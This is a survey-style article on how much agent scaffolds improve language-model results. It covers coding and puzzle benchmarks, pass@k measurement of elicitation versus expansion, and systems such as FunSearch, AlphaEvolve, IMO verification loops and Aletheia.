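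METR used the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and recalculates the horizons, to see how much they depend on chance. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything it did a little worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

METR checked whether the products had simply run out of tokens. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, and Claude Code's results were still improving somewhat near the limit. But when METR gave Claude Code 32 million tokens, its time horizon barely changed. METR also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might do better in Codex than plain GPT-5, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would be a large effect, so the Codex result does not rule out a large benefit from matching the model to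 the scaffold.

The tests also differed from normal use, in which people interact with the products and check their work, because METR's agents had to finish alone. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering to do more work, although no user was there to respond. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve the products' results.

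The comparison was also hard for the products to win because each was measured against whichever of METR's two scaffolds seemed to work better with its model. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

METR had also found no major improvement in earlier checks, including one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, so this evidence doesn't show a declining advantage. On the SWE-bench leaderboard, elaborate scaffolds added about 10 points to the same model. The two results don't contradict each other, because METR used different tasks and scaffolds, but the apparent trend depends on which earlier result is the starting point.

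Later coding studies mostly agree with METR about strong models. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares seven models in three scaffolds and finds no consistent winner. On its largest task set, the average difference between any two scaffolds was within 2 points, and eight of the twelve differences for single models were within 5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 ran natively in all three scaffolds. This setting was the most favourable to Claude Code, but any lead Claude Code had was small. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* made six pairwise comparisons of scaffolds across GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 and found only one significant difference, of 1.7 points.

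### A failed prediction about general assistants

Before running the tests in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered a prediction that the three leading models would show smaller gaps between scaffolds than two mid-range ones. The tests used 53 GAIA questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question.

The first of the three scaffolds was ReAct. The second had a planner, an actor that carried out subtasks, and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before using any tools. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffolds. A fault in Anthropic's API spoiled some attempts, so Starace calculated the gaps with and without those attempts.

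| Model | Level 1, without spoiled attempts | Level 2, all attempts | Level 2, without spoiled attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The prediction held on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the strongest Claude model had the largest gap once Starace removed the spoiled attempts. Starace concluded that the prediction was wrong.

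That conclusion is too broad. The prediction was about leading models as a group, and their average gap at Level 2 was still smaller than that of Haiku and Sonnet (12 points versus 15 counting all attempts, and 17 versus 24 excluding the spoiled ones). A formal test did show that scaffold effects differed between models, and Opus benefited from the two structured scaffolds more than most models did. This is good evidence against a steady decline in scaffold effects within the Claude family, but GPT-5.5 behaved much as predicted.

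The gap also measures how sensitive a model is to scaffolds, so a weak model can have a large gap without gaining anything from extra structure. Haiku's gap at Level 1 was large partly because writing a plan first sharply lowered its accuracy, to 22.6%.

The 28-point gap for Opus probably overestimates the value of structure. Opus scored 84% in the planner, actor and rater scaffold and 56% in ReAct, but ReAct also had a web browser instead of web search, and no text editor. The gap is also this large only when spoiled attempts are left out, and these may have involved particular kinds of questions. When Starace kept only the questions that every combination of model and scaffold at that level had completed at least once, the gaps were close to those for all attempts, which puts the Opus gap nearer to 14 points. Starace also turned reasoning off for all five models to control costs, and a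 scaffold that makes a model plan is likely to look better when the model can't use the reasoning it learned in training.

A similar pattern appears in research tasks, except that there the minimalist scaffold did best. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), the weaker model MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56.1% and 58.1% in every scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.7's scores varied much more. If these results hold more widely, a strong model can be more sensitive to its scaffold and still need less of one, because rigid procedures prevent it from using abilities that the weaker model lacks.

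### A specialised scaffold for visual puzzles

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive visual games in which an agent must work out the rules as it plays. Rodionov compared a general agent built on Codex with a specialised one and tried to explain why the specialised agent did better.

The specialised scaffold sorted past observations by level and attempt, required the model to maintain a written description of how the game worked, and handled resets after a lost attempt. It contained no secret rules or solutions. The general agent had the same information about levels and resets, and could have written such a description or organised its files the same way. Scores reflect how much of the games an agent completes and how efficiently it does so compared with people. The last column, calculated from Rodionov's results, shows how much of the gap between the general agent's score and 100% the specialised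 agent closed.

| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | General agent with automatic resets | Specialised agent | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 76% |

Whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models depends on the measure. The specialised agent's lead fell from about 18 points to 7, which suggests they do, but the agent eliminated a growing share of the remaining shortfall, which suggests they matter more. The lead in points is useful for estimating how much the average score will rise, while the share matters more to someone trying to eliminate the last few failures.

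The middle column shows the effect of having a script, rather than the model, decide when to reset the game. The general agent already had instructions in its prompt to reset after losing and to avoid resetting at other times. Rodionov had a few lines of code apply this rule instead, which closed between 34% and 60% of the gap.

Rodionov also changed a single instruction, telling the agent to stop and report when it was unsure instead of telling it to keep working until it finished. The report went to a script that replied with a reminder of the goal and no advice. This change raised average scores on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 points, and the general agent in the table already includes it. On command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, it had small, mixed effects, from −1.5 to +2.3 points.

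Better scores generally came with more computation. After weighting tokens by type, the specialised agent used about 4.5 times as many as the general one with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and about 1.5 times as many with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. Rodionov could not separate the effect of the procedures from that of the extra computation. Agents that reach later levels also play more of the game, so some of the extra computation was a result of success. Each average comes from only two or three runs through the 25 games.

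Overall, the choice of model mattered more than the scaffold. The general agent with GPT-5.6 Sol at extra high effort scored 77.3%, compared with 71.1% for the specialised agent with GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and used about a quarter as many weighted tokens.

### What training can absorb

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, training narrowed the gap between scaffolds, which gives some direct support to the argument that training absorbs them. The experiment used a very small model, but there are also results for a much larger one.

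*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report on a model that learned from varied tools and formats, reports the model's scores in eight scaffold configurations. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, scores ranged from 65.5% in OpenCode to 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they ranged from 84.1% in Codex to 90.6% in the minimal version of DeepSeek's own scaffold. The model's two highest scores on each benchmark came with the two minimal scaffolds.

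DeepSeek regards these results as evidence that the model transfers well between scaffolds. Varied training made most of these scaffolds usable, but the spread in scores was still 6.5 to 8.7 points, which is more than many new models gain over their predecessors.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of whether agents follow banking rules, includes both this model and its predecessor. The scaffold had a statistically significant effect on the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash but no detectable effect on V4.1-Flash. This fits the absorption argument, but the overall test for differences between models was not quite significant (p = 0.07), and a single pair of models is weak evidence for a trend.

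Training can also make an elaborate scaffold more useful. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train V4.1-Flash to work in teams, rewarding good results, delegation and speed. A lead agent can start teammates, send them messages and keep a shared list of tasks. On 172 ProgramBench tasks with an eight-hour deadline, the team's programs nearly matched the originals in 30% of runs, compared with 20% for a single agent. On FrontierSWE v2, a harder set of programming tasks, the team scored 32.9% after 20 hours and the single agent scored 28.2%.

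DeepSeek calls these results preliminary, and it compared the best team setup it had observed with the best single-agent setup available. The deadlines also limited time rather than tokens, so a team could do more work than a single agent before time ran out. Still, the experiment shows why absorption need not make scaffolds obsolete. The model learned when to delegate and what to tell its teammates, but software outside the model still carried the messages, kept the shared list and ran the teammates.

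The same is true of much else in a scaffold. Training may teach a model to request the right test or save the right note, but software still has to run the test and store the note. Permission checks and independent tests are useful partly because they don't depend on the model's judgement. Models are more likely to absorb planning prompts, reminders and fixed sequences of steps, since they can produce that structure themselves. Whether a larger model could do in one call everything a scaffold does in many is a separate, theoretical question.

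### Why the studies disagree

The choice of scaffold can make a large difference with very weak models. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, cite a comparison of six scaffolds and three lightweight coding models in which one model's success rate varied by up to 44 points depending on the scaffold. Their own experiment used models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. Mini-SWE-agent, which does well with strong models, produced none of the requested files in 69% of its runs, compared with 6% for Mingbird, a scaffold that Wang and Huang built for small models.

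Mingbird's main feature was a set of checks it ran before accepting a claim that a task was finished, but turning these off made no clear difference to the average score. Removing a rule that blocked repeated actions lowered the smallest model's score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. AutoGPT also often got stuck repeating actions, and a scaffold can still fix this problem for weak enough models. Even so, Wang and Huang couldn't tell whether scaffold effects rose or fell across their four model sizes, because the answer depended on which scaffolds and models they included.

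Rankings vary with the task in *Finding the Right Fit*, and *Harness-Bench* (2026) shows that whether scaffolds apparently matter less for stronger models depends on the score required for success. It covers ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. When an agent needed a score of only 0.8 to succeed, stronger models varied much less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). When it needed full marks, the relationship almost disappeared (+0.16). Stronger models may be able to do most of a task in any scaffold but still need a good one to complete it.

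Budgets matter because scaffolds that reach the same score can use very different amounts of computation. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Vats and Golev tested two recent models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, the scaffolds that used more tokens would have failed more often, widening the gap in success rates. Fifty tasks are also too few to rule out modest differences in accuracy, since 8 points is only four tasks.

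The evidence that scaffolds help less as models improve is therefore strongest for standard bug fixes, where strong models already score highly, developers have probably trained them on similar tasks, and the comparison is with a good minimal scaffold. On ProgramBench and ARC-AGI-3, adding well-chosen structure to the scaffold still raised the scores of some of the strongest models tested by about 7 to 9 points, usually at a higher cost. Those gains may shrink as developers train models to write whole programs and play unfamiliar games. If training is the main reason that scaffolds matter less for bug fixes, the benefit should keep shifting to tasks that developers haven't yet trained models to do.

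## Does a scaffold let a model solve new problems, or solve familiar ones more often?

A scaffold can raise a model's average score in two ways. It can help the model succeed more often on tasks it already solved occasionally (elicitation), or let it solve tasks it had never solved before (expansion). The 2023 hope that a good enough scaffold could turn GPT-4 into AGI depended on a great deal of expansion, because elicitation alone would only have made GPT-4 reliable at things it could already do sometimes. The difference also matters for systems that learn from their own successes, since they need at least one success on a task to learn from.

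### Measuring the difference with pass@k

Average success in a single attempt, pass@1, mixes the two effects together. To separate them, researchers give a system many attempts at each task and calculate pass@k, the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For each task, they run n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

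pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the overall figure is the average over all tasks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n recorded ones are all failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. It is tempting to put the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives 67%, but that shortcut is biased and comes out too low on average.

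One system can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@k. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, scaffold A solves five on 90% of attempts, scaffold B solves eight on 30% of attempts, and neither ever solves the rest.

| Attempts per task | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 40.8% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 77.7% |

Anyone who replaced B with A would see the average score almost double, while the number of solvable tasks fell from eight to five.

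The extra coverage is useful only if there is a way to recognise a correct answer. Chen and colleagues tested a code-writing model that solved 37.7% of short programming problems in one attempt and 77.5% in at least one of 100 attempts. When they chose one of the 100 answers by the model's own confidence instead of by running the tests, it solved only 44.5%.

### A small model that beats a large one, for ten attempts

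In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) applied this method to scaffolds. They used Meta-Harness, in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a scaffold and tests the result. To see whether the optimised scaffold let the model solve new tasks, they compared it with the original scaffold on the same model. For comparison, they also ran the original scaffold with a stronger model, either a larger one or the same one at higher reasoning effort.

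In LawBench, the model reads a description of a case and names the criminal charges. The original scaffold puts randomly chosen solved cases in the prompt, while the optimised one searches the same pool for relevant cases. Both systems attempted each of 100 test cases 64 times.

| Model and scaffold | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original | 18.9% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, optimised | 44.0% | 56% |
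| GPT-OSS-120B, original | 28.0% | 60% |

With one attempt, the optimised small model leads the large one by 16 points. The large model overtakes it at 11 attempts and is 4 points ahead at 64.

The small model improved mostly on cases it could already solve. With the original scaffold, it solved 53 of the cases at least once. With the optimised scaffold, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. The 49 cases it solved with both scaffolds account for 21.0 of the 25.1 points it gained at pass@1.

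Even the net gain of three cases looks fragile. The optimised scaffold normally rebuilt its memory of solved cases for each attempt. When Kim and colleagues had it build the memory once and reuse it, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@64 fell back to 53%. They set the models to always give their most likely output on these tests, so the attempts probably differed mainly because the prompts contained different examples. The original scaffold drew new examples at random for each attempt, which may have helped it solve more cases over 64 attempts. Optimising a scaffold for the large model had a similar effect, raising pass@1 from 28.0% to 38.7% and lowering pass@64 from 60% to 59%.

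The optimised scaffold can still be useful. A lawyer who asks for the charges in a new case has no answer key for picking the right reply out of 64, so the comparison of 44% with 28% matters more than that of 56% with 60%. In programming or mathematics, a test suite or proof checker can pick out the one correct answer, so the larger model's coverage would matter more.

### Hard questions and hard tasks

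Kim and colleagues also tested scaffolds that have to gather information or take actions. They compared Qwen3-8B with the four times larger Qwen3-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two Wikipedia articles. They also compared GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high reasoning effort on 168 AppWorld tasks, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. Each system made 128 attempts at each question or task.

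Kim and colleagues first had to fix the scoring on HotpotQA. The usual rule accepts only an exact match, so "Marcy Playground was formed first" counted as wrong when the expected answer was "Marcy Playground". Under that rule, the 32-billion-parameter model scored worse than the 8-billion-parameter one, and a scaffold could have gained many points just by shortening the model's answers. They instead accepted a reply if it contained the expected answer and a second model judged it correct.

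Over all the HotpotQA questions, two optimised scaffolds each put the small model ahead of the large one at pass@1. The results on the questions and tasks that the benchmarks label hard were less impressive:

| Solved at least once in 128 attempts | Original scaffold | Optimised scaffolds | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard HotpotQA questions | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% |
| Hard AppWorld tasks | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% |

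These percentages are consistent with sets of 41 hard HotpotQA questions and 63 hard AppWorld tasks. If those are the sizes, the optimised scaffolds solved at most one new HotpotQA question on net, while the larger model solved three. In AppWorld, the scaffolds solved four to six new tasks, and the better one tied with high reasoning effort. So the scaffolds somewhat expanded the range of AppWorld tasks the model could solve, though both comparisons depend on only a few problems.

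Kim and colleagues then repeated the HotpotQA optimisation with more hard questions. This raised pass@1 on hard questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost equal to the larger model's 59.5%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. All 40 scaffolds from one optimisation run scored below the larger model on hard questions at every number of attempts.

Some of the 40 scaffolds had better coverage of hard questions than the one the team selected. The team chose that one for its average success, so these experiments show what happens when developers optimise for the average. A search that rewarded the first success on an unsolved task might find scaffolds that expand coverage more.

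### How a better search query made a question solvable

The clearest case of expansion is a HotpotQA question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched twice, but its second query only restated the question. In all 128 attempts it missed the article on George Litto, and the model reported that the producer wasn't mentioned. The optimised scaffold used the results of the first search to write the second query. It reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts and gave the right answer in 122.

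The model could evidently answer the question once it had the right page, so the difference was its access to information. This may be why the optimised scaffolds kept up with stronger models better on HotpotQA and AppWorld than on the classification tests. On LawBench, a scaffold can only rearrange a fixed description and a fixed pool of examples. In a search or an app, each action determines what the model sees next, so a better action can lead to facts missing from the prompt.

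Retrying is a poor substitute for letting an agent use one search result to make the next search. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, give the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to look up the director and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, it can only guess the nationality, however many times it retries.

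Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove a similar point about computation. If a task requires the output of a function that turns any input into m random-looking bits, a model without tools can only guess, and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, while a model that can run the function always gets the answer. They also tested Qwen3-8B on 512 competition mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. On 15.4% of the problems, the version with a Python interpreter succeeded at least once and the text-only version never did. The reverse was true for 1.8%. However, only the version with the interpreter had received extra reinforcement learning, which may explain some of the difference.

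This suggests that tools, the most basic part of a scaffold, most expand the range of problems a model can solve. When two scaffolds both have a shell or a search engine, that range differs much less between them, unless one uses the tools badly, as in the *Blow Out* case.

A scaffold can also put tasks out of reach. Kim and colleagues moved their optimised classification scaffold to three new datasets, and pass@64 fell by 6 to 11 points on all of them. One reason was a rule that chose a prompt based on the number and length of the labels. For Banking77, a set of customer messages to a bank, it chose a prompt that allowed several answers. That prompt suits LawBench, where a defendant may face several charges, but Banking77 requires exactly one label per message. When a customer in the United States needed a new card, the system returned two labels, one of them correct, and got no credit.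 More attempts won't help much if the rule chooses the same unsuitable prompt each time.

### Stronger models and the problem of rare successes

Kim and colleagues used fairly small open models, one optimisation method and three optimisation runs per benchmark. Their results may not hold for the strongest models or for scaffolds designed by hand.

Failing every attempt also doesn't prove that a task was unreachable. A system with a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸), and if another scaffold then solves the task once, that success will look like an expansion. But almost any text has some tiny probability of appearing, so with enough attempts nearly every written answer is technically within reach. Expansion therefore only makes sense relative to a realistic number of attempts. The *Blow Out* question is convincing because the count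 went from 0 to 122, which chance can't explain.

This problem affects studies of stronger models more, because those studies made fewer attempts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, ran GPT-5.4 with four optimisation methods, two starting scaffolds and two benchmarks, making eight attempts per task. Of the 16 optimised agents, 11 had a higher average success rate and 10 had higher coverage. All 16 gained some tasks and lost others. One agent's average on 97 banking tasks rose by 5.2 points because it gained 13 tasks, though it lost 10 that the original agent had solved. Another agent's coverage rose by 11.3 points and its average by only 5.4, the opposite of the LawBench pattern. But an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, so some of these gains and losses would appear even if the scaffold hadn't changed.

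*Learning from Research* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that optimised scaffolds improved Qwen3.5-27B's results on 221 of 585 AppWorld tasks and GPT-5.4-mini's on 200. The models had already solved between 66% and 73% of the improved tasks at least once with the original scaffold. They had failed the rest every time, but in only three attempts, so the share they could already sometimes solve is probably higher.

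A simpler check is to compare rewriting the scaffold with plain retries, using the same number of attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared the two with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on command-line tasks. Five retries in the original scaffold solved 82.0% of the tasks on average, compared with 79.0% for five attempts that included rewriting the scaffold. On tasks that the optimiser hadn't seen, the rewritten scaffold did not raise the average.

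The same team found much larger gains on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, where agents could write new tools during play. With such tools, GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100, and no other setup they tried with that model scored nearly as high. These scores measure progress within a fixed number of moves, not pass@k, so it isn't clear whether repeated attempts with the original scaffold would have done as well. But a tool that compares two frames of a game gives the model information it might otherwise miss, much like the better search query.

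### The parallel dispute about reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues took their method from an argument about training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers greatly raises pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that this training mostly made existing solutions more likely and lost some rare ones, though many people had assumed that it taught models new ways to reason. They compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after the training. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version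 at 128 attempts.

One objection is that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and many attempts give it more chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if its reasoning is also correct, and finds that the trained models then do better than the original models at every number of attempts. But lucky guesses are unlikely to explain everything. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They saw the same reversal in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

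Other results fall between these positions. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a training run on a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The training seems to have first expanded what the model could do and then made it more reliable. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that models can learn to solve new hard problems but forget some easy ones, so the total number solved can hide the expansion.

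Zhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model as an agent with a search tool. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the first, the number it solved at least once rose from 77 to 81, with five gained and one lost. They present this as a real expansion of what the model can solve, but if training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. Their comparison with a copy trained to imitate expert searches on the same problems is stronger evidence. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the copy never did, and the copy solved only one that the reinforcement-trained model never did.

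*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that asking whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities makes little sense without specifying what the model could do beforehand. In its experiments on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning helped only models that already succeeded occasionally. If every attempt at a problem fails, all of them earn the same reward, and the model has nothing to learn from. Optimising a scaffold can avoid this obstacle, because the coding agent that rewrites the scaffold can read the record of a failed attempt. For example, it could notice that the second search merely repeated the question, and fix that without having seen a correct answer.

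## What have the strongest scaffolded systems achieved, and how much is due to the scaffold?

Scaffolded systems have had their most impressive successes in mathematics and algorithm design, where some of their results go beyond anything people had found, so the model can't have memorised them. But for some of the best-known cases, we don't have figures for the same model without the scaffold.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

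FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, pairs a language model with a program that scores its suggestions. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to look for large cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. Each point is a list of n numbers, all 0, 1 or 2, and lines can wrap around from 2 back to 0. In two dimensions, the points form a three-by-three grid and a cap set can contain four of them. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, far too many to try every combination. The search works as follows:

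1. A person writes a program that builds a cap set one point at a time, always adding the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The person also writes an evaluator, which runs the program and counts the points. At first, every point has the same priority.
2. The scaffold picks two earlier versions of the priority function, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
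3. The model writes a new version.
4. The evaluator runs it. The scaffold discards the new version if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise stores it with its score. The loop then returns to step 2.

The scaffold keeps several separate populations of programs so that one mediocre idea can't take over the search. Every four hours, it deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each with the best program from a surviving population.

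FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known, but only four of its 140 runs found one that large. The results took around a million samples from Codey, a coding model that the team chose for its speed. The first search for a better lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions raised it from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry in it and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the improvement came after people had narrowed the search.

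AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses a similar loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the model can write programs that themselves search for an answer, so one call to the model, which takes a lot of computation, leads to many search steps that each take little. AlphaEvolve's best-known result, described in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49.

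People still use AlphaEvolve to improve on expert work. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers had it modify a human-written program for finding bounds on the speed of matrix multiplication. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one GPU before being scored, and they recomputed the final bound in exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

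### How much of the search machinery is necessary?

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared such a system with much simpler ones on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve isn't public, so the paper used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Each method had $20 per problem and used models from the Gemini 2.5 family. The simplest method asked the model for many independent programs and kept the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second method showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. It also matched or slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a much smaller budget.

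Both simple methods are still scaffolds, because they call the model many times, run every program and keep the one with the best score. So the experiment supports the value of repeated attempts with a reliable check, and casts doubt only on more elaborate ways of choosing which programs to build on. Even that doubt is limited, because Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and because AlphaEvolve beat the simple methods on one problem. The goal there is to find as many vectors as possible that meet certain conditions, and AlphaEvolve found 593 while the simple methods found 438.

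How people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, all three methods reached 0.3482. Hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of circles in a square in all three runs with its usual expert advice, and in one of three without it.

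Other comparisons are mixed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that the methods for keeping programs varied and sharing them between populations were key to beating AlphaEvolve's results. Those tests used a fairly small open model, which may have depended more on the search. The choice of scaffold made little difference in a controlled comparison in *The Little Scientist* (2026), where the best programs from every scaffold scored between 0.857 and 0.877 on new data.

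A general coding agent can also improve algorithms without a fixed search procedure. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents such as Codex with OpenEvolve, an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve's design. With the same underlying model, neither approach was clearly better. The coding agent did better at improving an expert program for finding short round trips between cities, while OpenEvolve did better at scheduling jobs in a factory. The agents' gains on the round-trip program were no larger than people could get by adjusting one of its settings.

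### Huang and Yang's loop for Olympiad problems

Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought FunSearch was unsuitable for proving theorems because it was unclear how to usefully score a partly successful proof. A language model can instead read the proof and list its faults. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a scaffold that does this for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for high-school students.

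The model writes a solution and tries to improve it in a second call. In a third call, the model is told to act as a strict grader, checking the solution line by line and classifying any problems as critical errors or gaps in justification. The model can then review the grader's report for false alarms before correcting the solution and submitting it for grading again. The scaffold accepts a solution only after it passes the check five times, and rejects it if serious problems keep recurring. The model has no web search, code or other tools.

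| Competition and model | Score with the loop | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| High-school Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 31.6% |
| High-school Olympiad, Grok-4 | 85.7% | 21.4% |
| High-school Olympiad, GPT-5 | 85.7% | 38.1% |
| University competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 57.7% |

With each model, the loop solved five of the six Olympiad problems. The scores without the loop come from MathArena, an independent evaluation group. For the Olympiad, MathArena had each model write 32 solutions and choose one for human graders, so even the baseline had a little scaffolding. Finding and repairing specific faults was evidently much more effective than writing more solutions and letting the model choose.

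Some of the gain probably came from extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on its first attempt without finishing the problem. Each further call gave it up to 32,768 more. Huang and Yang also repeated the whole procedure, in parallel or in sequence, to get a correct solution. The university result is especially good evidence because MathArena ran the loop itself, on a competition held after the code was public.

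Huang and Yang concluded that the models already had the necessary ability and that the loop turned it into rigorous proofs. In the terms used earlier, they attribute the success mostly to elicitation. Their results don't settle this, since a model that runs out of reasoning tokens halfway through a proof might fail however many times it tries.

Training soon produced much of the same improvement. Gemini Deep Think, a DeepMind system that explores several ideas in parallel, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026, further training and other technical improvements had cut the computation Deep Think needed for a given score on Olympiad-style proofs by a factor of about 100.

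### Aletheia and research mathematics

Feng and colleagues built Aletheia, a DeepMind research agent, on top of Deep Think. One subagent writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. The team had noticed that a model could spot flaws in its finished solution that it had missed while writing, possibly because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Aletheia can also search the web, but this reduced invented references only after the team had trained the model extensively to use the tools.

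In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions. Human experts could give a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Technically correct, but answering a question Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |

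Nine of the last 13 already had solutions in the literature, leaving four problems where Aletheia had answered at least part of an open question. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four was substantial enough for a research paper by itself.

They then gave the 13 problems to Deep Think alone, with the same underlying model. It solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. The comparison probably exaggerates Aletheia's advantage, because the team had chosen problems that Aletheia had already solved. The test couldn't reveal any problems that Deep Think would solve and Aletheia would miss, and Aletheia might not solve all 13 again. But Deep Think already explores several ideas at once, so the comparison may understate how much scaffolding adds to a single call to the model.

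The team also had Deep Think try to reproduce Aletheia's contributions to five research papers. Deep Think succeeded on three with about the same amount of computation, though one of its results was weaker. It failed to calculate a family of constants called eigenweights, which Aletheia had calculated without human help. It also failed on the more important of two questions about systems of interacting particles. So the scaffold seems to have made a difference on some research problems, but Deep Think could match many of Aletheia's successes.

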